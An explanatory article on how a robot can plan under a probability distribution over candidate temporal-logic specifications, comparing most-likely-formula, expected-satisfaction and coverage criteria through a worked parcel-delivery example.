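# Acting when the temporal rule is uncertain: how to plan with a probability distribution over candidate formulas

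## The problem: several candidate rules and one action to choose

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how events should unfold over time. Computer scientists developed it to specify and check the behavior of hardware and software, and roboticists now use it to write down tasks such as "visit the kitchen every hour," "stay within range of the wifi router," and "never drive on the epoxy floor." Because each formula has an exact meaning, anyone with a record of what a robot did can work out whether it complied, and a planning program can search for behavior that will comply.

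Writing these formulas by hand takes training, so many robots get them by other means. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) distinguish two main routes. In one, a person states the task, either as a formula or in an easier form, such as ordinary language, that software converts into a formula. In the other, software infers the formula from examples of good (and sometimes bad) behavior. Either route can produce several formulas that fit the evidence, each with some probability of being the one the person meant. These candidate formulas are written φ1, φ2 and so on, and the probability distribution over them is called the belief. The robot must still choose an action, and an action that complies with one candidate may violate another.

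### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977. LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are simple statements, such as "the robot is in the lab", that are either true or false at each moment. These truth values can change as the robot acts, and their sequence over one execution of the task is called a trace. Each possible trace either satisfies or violates a given LTL formula.

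Formulas combine propositions through the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and through operators that refer to time. Three of these matter most:

- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step.
- G p, "always p": p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

Until is the basic operator of the three, because F p is shorthand for "true until p" and G p is shorthand for ¬F¬p, meaning that p never fails. Until can also express order, as in ¬deliver U scan, which requires that no delivery happen before a scan. Because p U q requires q to come true at some point, a robot that never scans violates this formula even if it never delivers.

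LTL formulas usually describe traces that run forever, while a robot's record at any moment is finite. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, defines a finite trace as "good" for a formula if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "bad" if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. A formula is co-safety if every trace that satisfies it begins with a good finite part, so a finite record can confirm it. A formula is safety if every trace that violates it begins with a bad finite part, so a finite record can refute it.

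F deliver is a co-safety formula. One delivery confirms it, but no finite wait without a delivery refutes it, since the delivery could still come. G ¬c, "never enter corridor c", is a safety formula. One step into the corridor refutes it, but staying out for any finite time doesn't confirm it. Formulas with U, like the scanning rule above, are also co-safety formulas. Some formulas belong to neither class. For example, G F kitchen requires the robot to keep returning to the kitchen forever, so no finite record can confirm or refute it.

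Many practical tasks combine a goal with a prohibition, as in "deliver the parcel and never enter corridor c". No finite record could confirm such a formula over an endless trace. But a delivery run ends, and tasks like this can be specified in LTL on finite traces, a variant that has the same syntax as LTL but, as *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) explains, interprets formulas over traces that end. It is then natural to judge every formula on the whole trace at the end of the run.

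A robot can fall short of such a formula by failing to finish the task or by doing something the formula rules out. Completion is the probability that the robot finishes the task part of the formula. Breach is the probability that it violates a prohibition or an ordering in the true formula. For example, a robot that stalls in a permitted corridor fails to complete its task without committing a breach.

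### Markov decision processes and policies

Planning also requires a model of how the world responds to actions. The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. A labeling function specifies which atomic propositions are true in each state, so every path through the states produces a trace.

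A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far. It may pick at random, with fixed probabilities. Together, the policy and the MDP determine the probability of each trace, and therefore the probability that the trace satisfies a given formula. With a single formula φ, the usual goal is to find the policy that maximizes this probability, as *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains. A typical φ is the "reach-avoid" formula ¬B U T, which requires reaching a target state in T without first entering a bad state in B.

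A second formula complicates planning even in very small problems. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives an example with five states and two places to reach, x and y. The agent begins at one of two starting points, each with probability 0.5. At the first, one action leads to x and leaves the agent stuck there. The other action reaches y with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, and from y the agent returns to the start. An agent with a memory can keep trying for y until it succeeds and then go to x, so it is certain to reach both. An agent that chooses using only its current position and the time has no such guarantee, because it may go to x before it has reached y.

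At the second starting point the agent can reach x or y but never both. Suppose it must reach y with overall probability at least 0.9 and should otherwise reach x as often as possible. Under the best policy, the agent goes from the second starting point to x with probability 0.2 and to y with probability 0.8. Overall it reaches y with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and x with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Without randomization the agent would have to go to y every time from the second starting point, and its probability of reaching x would drop to 0.5. Policies with memory and randomization are therefore worth allowing whenever the agent has more than one formula to consider.

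### Where a belief comes from

A robot can learn to set a table by watching a teacher. Shah, Li and Shah (2020) point out in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* that if the teacher always places the dishes before the cutlery, the order could be a social convention or pure coincidence, since the demonstrations fit both explanations.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, turn this kind of evidence into probabilities. Each candidate formula is a conjunction of conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the robot must eventually complete, and orderings between subtasks. Bayes' rule gives each candidate a probability proportional to its prior multiplied by the likelihood of the demonstrations if that candidate were true. The true likelihood would depend on the teacher and the setting, which the learner knows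 little about, so the method uses a substitute that depends on the formula alone. A candidate with N clauses receives a weight proportional to 2^N for each demonstration that satisfies it and a very small weight for each demonstration that violates it.

This favors stricter formulas as long as the data fit them. For example, suppose two candidates start out equally probable: "place the plates and the cutlery", which has two clauses, and "place both, plates first", which has three. Every plates-first demonstration doubles the odds in favor of the stricter candidate. After five, the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. A single demonstration with the cutlery first would all but eliminate the stricter candidate. The doubling is reasonable if a teacher with no rule would put the plates first about half the time, but less reasonable if the teacher does so out of habit, because a habit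 produces the same demonstrations as a rule and the method will come to favor the rule.

The recordings may also contain errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with traces corrupted by sensor faults, measurement errors or lost data. For each recorded trace, the method generates a group of slightly different traces that might be what really happened. It then looks for a minimal formula that agrees with at least one trace in every group. The method seeks a formula rather than a probability distribution over formulas, but it shows that the same recordings can support different formulas depending on which entries one trusts.

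Language is the other main source of uncertainty about the rule. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) starts from the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The phrase "while avoiding A" may apply only to reaching C or to the whole instruction. A robot that drives through A to reach B complies with the first reading and violates the second. A translator that returns a single formula has to pick one reading, and the user may never find out that there was a choice.

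Their translator, published in March 2026, keeps both. It works in three steps:

1. A parser retains up to 40 grammatical analyses of the sentence, each with a score.
2. Fixed templates turn each analysis into a draft formula. The target language is signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that covers continuous signals and explicit time limits.
3. The program discards drafts that do not form a proper formula, merges equivalent ones and adds up their scores.

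Dividing each score by the total gives probabilities. For the instruction above, the narrow reading gets 0.68 and the wide reading 0.32.

Fushimi and colleagues tested the translator on 12 sentences. It returned one formula for each of the seven sentences with a single reading, and it recovered all 14 readings of the other five. ChatGPT, working from a fixed prompt, recovered 11 of the 14. The test was small and used sentence patterns that the templates cover, and the translator needs explicit time limits in the instruction. The probabilities call for more caution than the formulas, because they reflect how the parser ranks the readings and nobody has checked them against what speakers mean. For an instruction to reach B and then C while avoiding A, the parser gives a probability of 0.99 to the reading in which the ban on A covers only the second leg of the trip. A robot that relied on that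 figure could pass through A on the way to B, even if the user meant the ban to cover the whole trip. Tumova and colleagues mention other recent work that aims to guarantee that translations are correct.

### Uncertainty about the rule and uncertainty about the world

The probabilities in a belief describe uncertainty about which formula is true, while those in an MDP describe uncertainty about what will happen when the robot acts, such as whether a door will be open, a wheel will slip or a gripper will hold.

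Most research on temporal logic under uncertainty treats the world as uncertain and the formula as given. Tumova and colleagues list noisy perception, external disturbances such as wind and ocean currents, and hard-to-model physical contact as sources of uncertainty. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* distinguishes action effects that a planner can assign probabilities to from those it cannot, such as an adversary's moves. The uncertainty is also about the world in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025), where a robot must go to region 1 and then region 2 but has only probabilities for where they are. The rule is fixed, and the robot can resolve its uncertainty by exploring.

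The robot cannot learn which rule is correct by exploring. Its sensors detect where it is and whether its last action worked, and the policy can react to both. But unless a person gives feedback, nothing in the environment indicates whether the scan was a requirement or a coincidence. The policy therefore cannot depend on which formula is true, and the same policy has to perform acceptably under every candidate.

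A policy can be described by its satisfaction vector (p_1, ..., p_n), where p_i is the probability that the policy produces a trace that satisfies candidate φi. Each p_i accounts for uncertainty about the world. Uncertainty about the rule is represented separately by the belief, which gives the probability b_i that φi is the true formula. Better motors and sensors would raise the entries of the vector without changing the belief, while a clarification from the user would change only the belief.

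### The delivery example

A small example makes it possible to compare different ways of choosing on the same numbers, which are invented for the purpose. A robot has to take a parcel from a depot to an office before the office closes. The run ends when the robot hands over the parcel or when the office closes, whichever comes first. There are three candidate formulas:

- φ1, deliver the parcel: F deliver, with probability 0.5.
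- φ2, deliver the parcel, but scan it first: F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan), with probability 0.3.
- φ3, deliver the parcel and never enter corridor c: F deliver ∧ G ¬c, with probability 0.2.

The robot can reach the office by a short route through corridor c or a long route that avoids it. It can also scan the parcel at the depot or skip the scan, so it has four possible plans.

| Plan | What the robot does | φ1 (0.5) | φ2 (0.3) | φ3 (0.2) |
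|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goes through c without scanning | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Scans, then goes through c | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | Scans, then takes the long way | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | Takes the long way without scanning | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

Each row is a satisfaction vector. Plan A always delivers on time, so it satisfies φ1 with certainty. It never scans and always enters c, so it never satisfies φ2 or φ3.

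Both precautions take time and can make the robot late. The scan delays its departure, and in 5% of runs under plan B the robot passes through c and reaches the office after closing. The long way is slower and less predictable, and under plan D the robot arrives too late in 20% of runs. Plan C combines both delays. If the risks were independent, the robot would arrive on time with probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The actual probability is 0.70, because the scan leaves the robot less time to deal with a blocked passage on the long way.

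An entry below 1 can reflect a broken rule or a failure to deliver the parcel on time. Plan C fails 30% of the time under every candidate, but only because the parcel arrives too late. It never breaks the scanning rule or the ban on the corridor. Plan A has zeros because the robot breaks the rule on every run if φ2 or φ3 is true. Plan D fails in both ways if φ2 is true. The robot breaks the rule by delivering an unscanned parcel in 80% of runs, and it delivers nothing in the other 20%.

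Any trace that satisfies φ2 or φ3 contains a delivery and so also satisfies φ1, which is why no plan has a higher entry for φ2 or φ3 than for φ1. The robot can also mix plans by choosing one at random. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between A and D, its satisfaction vector is the average of their rows, (0.90, 0, 0.40).

### What it could mean to satisfy a belief

Suppose the robot follows plan B. It scans the parcel, drives through corridor c, arrives on time and delivers the parcel. This trace satisfies φ1 and φ2 but violates φ3. There is no settled answer to whether the robot has satisfied the belief. One could say yes, because the trace satisfies the most probable formula. One could say that it satisfies two of the three candidates, or candidates with a combined probability of 0.8. One could also say no, because there is a 0.2 chance that corridor c was forbidden.

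Logic gives no way to choose between these answers. A finished trace either satisfies a formula or violates it, but a probability distribution over formulas has no truth value on a trace. Shah, Li and Shah therefore hold that satisfying a belief over formulas has no unique interpretation.

A robot that satisfies every candidate formula satisfies the true one, whichever it is, but this is impossible when two candidates contradict each other, as G ¬c and F c do. Even when it is possible, satisfying them all may restrict the robot more than anyone wants. The workshop abstract *Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications* gives the example of a driver who crosses the solid center line of a two-lane road to pass a stopped vehicle. The driver breaks a rule but, with due care, remains safe, so satisfying all the formulas is sufficient for safety in such a case but not necessary. Shah, Wadhwania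 and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, likewise warn that a policy that tries to satisfy many candidates at once may constrain the task more than the teacher intended.

In the delivery example, plan C is the only one of the four plans that can satisfy all three candidates. However, it carries a 30% chance that the parcel does not arrive, and the most probable formula requires only that it arrive. No plan can be eliminated by comparing it with the others, because in every pair, each plan does better than the other on at least one candidate. Choosing between plans therefore requires deciding how much a gain under one candidate is worth against a loss under another.

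## Acting on the most likely formula

The simplest way to act on a belief is to plan as if the most probable candidate, φ*, were certainly true. Under this most-likely criterion, the robot follows the policy with the best chance of satisfying φ*, and the other candidates have no influence on what it does. Shah and colleagues write the criterion as a reward of 1 for a finished trace that satisfies φ* and −1 for one that does not. A policy that satisfies φ* with probability p has an average reward of 2p − 1, so maximizing the average reward also maximizes p.

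### The case for a single formula

Once only φ* remains, the robot can plan with existing software for single formulas. Such software typically converts the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that tracks what the robot still has to do. An automaton for a whole belief has to follow every candidate at once, and in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Shah and colleagues report that, for a table-setting task with 25 candidates, the automaton for all 25 had 3,025 states and the one for the most likely formula had 193. The planner must combine each automaton state with each of the 256 possible states of the table, which makes 774,400 combinations for the full belief and 49,408 for the single formula.

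Using a single formula also makes the robot's behavior easier to explain. If the robot takes a longer route, an engineer can point to the clause that rules out the corridor. With many candidate formulas, the engineer would have to explain their probabilities and what the robot gave up under each.

When one candidate holds nearly all the probability, the robot loses little by ignoring the rest. If φ*, which has probability b*, is true, no other policy does better than the chosen one. If another candidate is true, the chosen policy might always fail where a different policy would always succeed. Ignoring the other candidates therefore lowers the robot's chance of satisfying the true formula by at most 1 − b*. The loss is at most 3 percentage points when b* = 0.97, but could be as much as 50 when b* = 0.5.

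### Translators that return one formula

Many robots act on the most likely formula by default, because their planners accept the one formula that a translator returns. In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier translators for treating a language model's output as ground truth. Fushimi and colleagues likewise wrote in March 2026 that existing methods mainly look for one best formula.

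This was still the usual practice in November 2026, when *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) presented a translator small enough to run on a robot's own computer. To translate "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", it needs to answer only four questions: whether there is a place to visit, which place that is, whether there is a place to avoid, and which place that is. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer. The program then keeps the most probable answer to each question, discards the probabilities and joins the resulting clauses with "and". By design, it never asks the user for clarification.

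Other recent systems differ in their methods but also end with one formula. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) improves the step that links the words of an instruction to the objects and actions defined for the robot. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026), the software turns the formula back into English with fixed templates, and the user has to confirm the result before planning starts. This can catch a wrong formula, but the user sees only one reading and may not notice that a clause is missing. Fushimi and colleagues remain an exception because they produce a scored list of candidates.

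Translators are now accurate enough to make acting on the most likely formula tempting. Schön and colleagues tested two large cloud models on three sets of instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 returned a formula equivalent to the reference in 91.0%, 74.0% and 97.2% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 88.5%, 73.3% and 96.2%. Both models scored lowest on the second set, which has unusually nested formulas.

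These figures are averages over many instructions, so they do not give the probability that the formula for a particular instruction is right. They also depend on how the testers resolved ambiguous instructions. Sundarsingh and colleagues, who supplied the first of the three sets, describe a command to avoid a region until the robot reaches a certain street "while delivering" an item to an office. This could mean that the delivery can happen at any time, or that it must come after the robot reaches the street. The researchers chose the first reading as the reference, so they count a translation that follows the second as an error. *LTLGuard* (2026) also reports that one requirement may allow several plausible formulas that are not equivalent.

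### What happens to the other candidates

In the delivery example, φ* is φ1, so the robot follows plan A. It skips the scan and drives through corridor c. Plan A has a completion of 1 and a breach of 0.5, which is the combined probability of φ2 and φ3.

The robot rejects plan B because it does 5 percentage points worse under φ1, and ignores its 95-point gain under φ2. Even if scanning took no time, the two plans would only tie. Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that must avoid one location and visit another. Three candidate formulas name different locations to visit, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The agent could visit all three, but planning for the most likely formula guarantees a visit only to the first. A planner could break ties in favor of the next most probable formula, but this helps only when a precaution doesn't worsen performance under the most likely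 one.

The size of the leading candidate's margin makes no difference either. Suppose the robot had this belief instead:

| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Deliver | 0.28 |
| Deliver, scan first, never enter corridor c | 0.24 |
| Deliver, scan first, never enter corridor d | 0.24 |
| Deliver, scan first, never enter the kitchen | 0.24 |

The first candidate is the most likely, so the robot skips the scan. The other three all require the scan, so the probability that the true formula requires it is 0.72. Those three differ in which place to avoid, which splits the 0.72 among them and leaves each less likely than the first. Similarly, in the table-setting task, the most likely formula lacked an ordering that the true formula contained, and the robot often violated that ordering.

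Real translations can produce margins as narrow as this. In one test sentence from Fushimi and colleagues, a robot must reach B and then C or D "while avoiding A". Their translator gives a probability of 0.500 to the reading in which the robot must avoid A after B wherever it goes next, and 0.479 to the reading in which it must avoid A only if it goes to D. The stricter reading happens to be more probable, and a robot that complies with it also complies with the other. But if little more than one percentage point moved from the first reading to the second, the second would become more probable, and a robot acting on it could cross A on its way to C.

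### Dependence on how the formulas are written

The same belief can also lead to different choices depending on how it is written. Exactly the same traces satisfy the formulas F deliver and ¬G¬deliver. Suppose the belief in the delivery example lists both, with probability 0.25 each, in place of φ1 with 0.5. Now φ2 is the most likely formula, with probability 0.3, so the robot switches to plan B, which has the best chance of satisfying φ2. The switch protects the robot if φ2 is true, but only by accident, since the possible rules and their probabilities haven't changed.

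The obvious fix is to merge equivalent formulas and add up their probabilities before choosing. As Bayat and colleagues explain, formulas written differently can be equivalent, meaning that the same traces satisfy them, and software such as Spot can check this automatically. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of check to choose a formula by vote. A language model writes 20 paraphrases of a command, and a second model proposes 10 formulas for each. Spot sorts the 200 formulas into groups of equivalents, and the robot plans for the largest group.

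Wu and colleagues argue that this vote makes a translator highly reliable if it is right more than half the time, which would be true if its errors were independent. A translator with a 60% chance of being right on each try would then produce a majority of correct formulas among the 200 samples more than 99% of the time. But all the samples start from the same sentence. If that sentence is ambiguous and the model tends toward one reading, more samples only make that reading win more clearly, so the vote gives little evidence of what the user meant.

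Merging has two further limits:

- **It does not combine formulas that are only nearly equivalent.** Suppose "deliver" has probability 0.4 and "deliver, scan first" has 0.6. Someone then divides the second candidate into two versions with 0.3 each, one that requires the scan to happen at the depot and one that allows it anywhere. The versions are not equivalent, so they stay separate and "deliver" wins. Sundarsingh and colleagues merge more loosely when they compare names: their program can treat "red box" and "red package" as the same object if their meanings are similar enough. If the threshold is too low, however, the program may also merge objects that are really different.
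- **It depends on the type of trace.** On endless traces, F G p is stricter than G F p, because it requires p to hold permanently from some point on. On finite traces, both require only that p hold at the last step, so they are equivalent. A checker that assumes endless traces would keep them apart even if the planner works with finite ones.

### Deciding clause by clause

Another repair is to choose clauses instead of whole formulas. The marginal probability of a clause is the sum of b_i over the candidates φi that imply it. The robot keeps each clause whose marginal probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, and plans for all of them together. Rewriting a candidate in an equivalent form doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on what the candidate implies. The two versions of the scanning rule both imply that a scan comes before the delivery, so their probabilities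 add for that clause. The result still depends on which clauses someone decides to test.

With the four candidates in the table above, delivery has a marginal probability of 1, the scan 0.72, and each ban on a place 0.24. The robot now scans the parcel before delivering it, which is an improvement. But it drops all three bans, even though there is a 0.72 probability that one of them is in force. The formula it plans for is not among the candidates, so under the belief it has probability 0 of being the complete rule.

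This method doesn't change the plan in the original delivery example. The marginal probabilities of the scan (0.3) and the ban on corridor c (0.2) are both below the threshold of 0.5, so the robot drops both rules and again chooses plan A, with a breach probability of 0.5. A lower threshold would keep more rules. Using a threshold of 0.5 means treating an unnecessary precaution and a broken rule as equally bad, though the user rarely sees them that way.

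Clauses that are each probable may also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a robot has three equally probable candidates: deliver to both the office and the lab, deliver to the office but not the lab, or deliver to the lab but not the office. The clauses "deliver to the office", "deliver to the lab" and "do not deliver to both" each have a marginal probability of 2/3, so a robot that keeps every clause with a probability above 0.5 ends up with a contradiction.

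This cannot happen with only two clauses, because if both have marginal probabilities above 0.5, at least one candidate must imply both. More generally, k clauses are compatible if each has a marginal probability above 1 − 1/k, provided that no candidate contradicts itself. The probabilities that each clause is missing then add up to less than 1, so at least one candidate must imply them all. The threshold is 2/3 for three clauses and 0.9 for ten.

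The translator of Schön and colleagues answers each question separately, so in effect it chooses the formula clause by clause. Its design guarantees correct syntax, but the formula can still be contradictory. Small doubts also accumulate, so a formula with ten independent clauses, each right with probability 0.9, is right with a probability of only about 0.35.

Sundarsingh and colleagues measured how much a translator can gain by not always accepting the top answer. Their system builds a formula one symbol at a time. When it always took the most frequent answer, it translated 87.4% of 182 tasks correctly. In separate tests on the same kind of task, it could consult a second model and then the user when it was unsure, and it succeeded on 94% to 99% of them, depending on the target. The user had to help with at most 4% of the formulas.

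### When the criterion is defensible

Planning for the most likely formula is reasonable if, after merging, it has nearly all the probability and violating one of the others would do little harm. The limit of 1 − b* on the loss is the same whether a violation delays a parcel or causes a collision, so even b* = 0.97 may be too low if the remaining 3% belongs to a rule that prevents injuries.

The probability must also be reliable, and one that is accurate for familiar instructions may be too high for new ones. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated their system on one kind of task, then tested it on others, such as communication and human-robot interaction. It succeeded in only 79.5% to 84.5% of those cases, against targets of 95% to 99%.

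A lower probability matters less when φ* implies all the other candidates, since a trace that satisfies φ* then satisfies the true formula too. The risk of violating the true formula is greatest when the most probable candidate is the least strict.

Shah and colleagues suggest the criterion for cases where computing power or time is short and the belief consists of a few likely formulas and many improbable ones. The delivery example does not fit this description. It has only three candidate formulas, so planning for all of them takes little computation. Its most probable formula is the least demanding and has a probability of only one half.

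## Maximizing expected satisfaction

A robot that plans only for φ1 ignores plan B's large advantage under φ2. It can take such advantages into account by averaging a policy's results over all the candidates, with each candidate weighted by its probability. This average is the policy's expected satisfaction:

b_1 p_1 + b_2 p_2 + ... + b_n p_n

Since φi is the true formula with probability b_i, the sum is also the overall probability that the robot satisfies the true formula. In the delivery example:

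- Plan A: 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50
- Plan B: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.76
- Plan C: 0.70, the same under every candidate
- Plan D: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56

Plan B scores highest, so the robot scans the parcel and drives through corridor c. Plan B's completion is 0.95, slightly below plan A's 1, but its breach is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for plan A.

Shah and colleagues express the criterion as a reward for a finished trace. The robot gains b_i for each candidate φi that the trace satisfies and loses b_i for each one it violates. An on-time run of plan B has a reward of 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a late run has a reward of −1, so the average is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.52. In their later work on interactive training, they convert a trace's reward R back into the probability that the trace is acceptable, 0.5 × (1 + R). An average reward of 0.52 corresponds to 0.76, the expected satisfaction of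 plan B.

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language seldom maximize expected satisfaction. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) assume that a planner executes one formula "rather than weighing several." Their system either passes a single formula to the planner or withholds it, and they calibrate the system to keep the rate of wrong formulas that get through below a chosen limit. If a translator also supplies probabilities, a planner can instead combine all the candidates into a single reward, their expected satisfaction, and maximize it.

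### Average regret and the value of knowing the rule

Shah and colleagues call this criterion "minimum regret." Regret under φi is p_i* − p_i, where p_i* is the highest probability of satisfying φi that any policy can achieve. The average regret of a policy is

Σ b_i (p_i* − p_i) = Σ b_i p_i* − Σ b_i p_i.

The first sum on the right does not depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest expected satisfaction also has the lowest average regret.

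The name is easy to confuse with minimax regret, which minimizes the largest regret instead of the average. Plan B has a regret of 0.80 under φ3, while plan C's regret never exceeds 0.30, so C is better than B under minimax regret. *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications*, a workshop poster by Shah and Shah (2019), describes minimizing average regret more plainly, as maximizing satisfaction weighted by probability.

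The sum Σ b_i p_i* is the average success rate of a robot that learns the true rule before it sets out. It would follow plan A under φ1, B under φ2 and D under φ3, for an average of 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.945. Plan B achieves 0.76 without that knowledge, so its average regret is 0.185, which is the value of knowing the true rule. Asking a person is therefore worthwhile even if the delay makes the robot late more often, as long as the delay lowers the average success rate by less than 18.5 percentage points.

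The same calculation can show which question to ask. Suppose the robot can ask only whether corridor c is forbidden. It then follows plan D if the answer is yes, succeeding with probability 0.80, and plan B if the answer is no, succeeding with probability 0.95. The average is 0.92, a gain of 0.16. Asking only whether the scan is necessary raises the average to 0.845, a gain of 0.085. The corridor question raises the average almost twice as much, even though the scanning rule is more probable, because the robot already plans to scan and loses little by not knowing whether it has to.

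### Compatible and conflicting rules

A robot that maximizes expected satisfaction will hedge when it gives up little by doing so. Each candidate that a trace satisfies adds its full probability to the score. In the earlier example with three locations to visit, visiting only the most probable one scores 0.40, while visiting all three scores 1. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained with this criterion visited all three.

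An agent cannot hedge when the rules conflict. In another of their examples, two candidates with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 each require a visit to a different place and forbid visiting a third. The remaining candidate, with probability 0.8, requires a visit to the third place. Going there scores 0.8 and visiting the other two places scores 0.2, so the agent always goes to the third place.

The choice would be just as one-sided if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49. Tossing a coin between two policies gives the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the better score. Randomizing therefore never raises expected satisfaction, but it can help when the robot must also keep the probability of some outcome above a set level, as in Xuan and Wang's example.

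Expected satisfaction also avoids the problems with wording and split probabilities that affect the most-likely criterion. Dividing φ1 into two equivalent formulas with probability 0.25 each leaves every plan's score unchanged. In the earlier example, where three stricter candidates had probability 0.24 each and "deliver" had 0.28, a delivery without a scan scores 0.28, while one that follows a scan and avoids at least one of the three forbidden places scores at least 0.52.

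### When a precaution is worth taking

Plan C is plan B with one more precaution, the detour around corridor c. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on b_3, the probability of φ3. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.95 unless φ3 is true, so its expected satisfaction is 0.95 × (1 − b_3). Plan C always scores 0.70. It does better than B if

0.70 > 0.95 × (1 − b_3), that is, if b_3 > 0.25 / 0.95 ≈ 0.26.

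In the example b_3 is 0.2, so the robot takes the corridor.

More generally, suppose a precaution lowers the success rate from s to s′ under every candidate the robot could otherwise satisfy, and skipping it guarantees a violation of a rule that has probability b. The precaution is worthwhile if b exceeds (s − s′)/s. For the scan, s is 1 and s′ is 0.95, so the threshold is only 0.05. (Here one must compare φ2 with φ1 alone, since neither plan A nor plan B can satisfy φ3. With b_3 at 0.2, the scan pays off once φ2 has a probability above 0.04.)

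If φ3 becomes more probable while φ1 and φ2 keep their ratio of 5 to 3, the robot switches from plan B to plan C when b_3 passes 0.26, and from C to D at about 0.67. It makes the second switch because φ2 has become too improbable to justify the scanning delay in addition to the detour.

A precaution that does not lower the success rate has a threshold of zero, so the robot takes it however improbable the rule is. A policy can therefore become more restrictive than the teacher intended, as Shah and colleagues warn. In one of their table-setting examples, the robot has to place a bowl, and there is a 0.3 probability that a plate must come first. The robot always places the plate first, even though the teacher probably never required it. This makes the robot less flexible, which the formulas do not measure. A small penalty for each action would discourage unnecessary steps, but someone would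 have to choose its size.

### Counting formulas instead of weighting them

Shah and colleagues also define a criterion, coverage, that ignores how probable each candidate is. Coverage is the sum p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_n, which is the average number of candidates that the robot satisfies. The corresponding reward gives a trace 1 for each candidate it satisfies and −1 for each one it violates.

| Plan | Expected satisfaction | Coverage | Coverage with φ1 listed twice |
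|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.76 | 1.90 | 2.85 |
| C | 0.70 | 2.10 | 2.80 |
| D | 0.56 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

Maximizing coverage selects plan C, but it selects plan B if φ1 is listed twice. Dividing coverage by the number of formulas, as Shah and Shah do on their poster, gives expected satisfaction under a belief that all the formulas are equally probable. With three formulas, φ3 has a weight of 1/3, which is above the precaution threshold of 0.26. Listing φ1 twice lowers that weight to 1/4, which is below the threshold, so the detour is no longer worthwhile.

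Merging equivalent formulas first, as Fushimi and colleagues do, prevents this error but does not help with nearly equivalent formulas, such as the "scan at the depot" and "scan anywhere" versions of the scanning rule. If both replace φ2 on the list, a robot that scans at the depot satisfies both, so plan B again gets 2.85 and plan C gets 2.80.

Ignoring the probabilities can also lead the robot to violate a rule that is very likely correct. In the example with conflicting candidates, coverage favors satisfying the two candidates with a combined probability of 0.2 over the one with probability 0.8, because it counts only how many candidates are satisfied.

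Counting formulas makes more sense when they come from different experts, which is the use that Shah and colleagues suggest. If two chefs disagree about how to set a table, neither rule need be mistaken, since each can describe what one chef wants. Coverage gives each chef's rule one vote, so a rule that two experts share should count twice. The poster's phrase "unique formulas" suggests removing duplicates, which would take away one expert's vote.

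A related problem arises when a designer sets several objectives that no strategy can guarantee together. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) introduces several definitions of the best strategy for such cases. Some of them let the strategy exploit the environment's actual behavior instead of always planning for the worst case.

### Late deliveries and broken rules

Expected satisfaction scores a late parcel and a trip through a forbidden corridor the same, at zero. Plan B has a 24% chance of failing, made up of a 20% chance that the corridor it uses is forbidden and a 4% chance that the parcel is only late. Plan C has a 30% chance of failing, always because the parcel is late. Someone who minds using a forbidden corridor more than delivering late could reasonably prefer Plan C.

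This objection applies more to the scores than to averaging them. A designer can attach an extra cost to serious violations and still choose the plan with the best average. Even a small change in the scoring can affect which plan is chosen. Shah and colleagues give their planner a reward of 0, instead of −1, if a run ends before every formula has been either satisfied or violated. If late deliveries count this way, plan B averages 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and plan C averages 0.70, so the robot takes the detour.

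Another objection is that the robot may knowingly break an improbable rule on every run, as plan B does if φ3 is true. But at a probability of 0.2, the detour would cause more failures than it prevented. This is a good answer for a single delivery, provided that all failures are equally bad.

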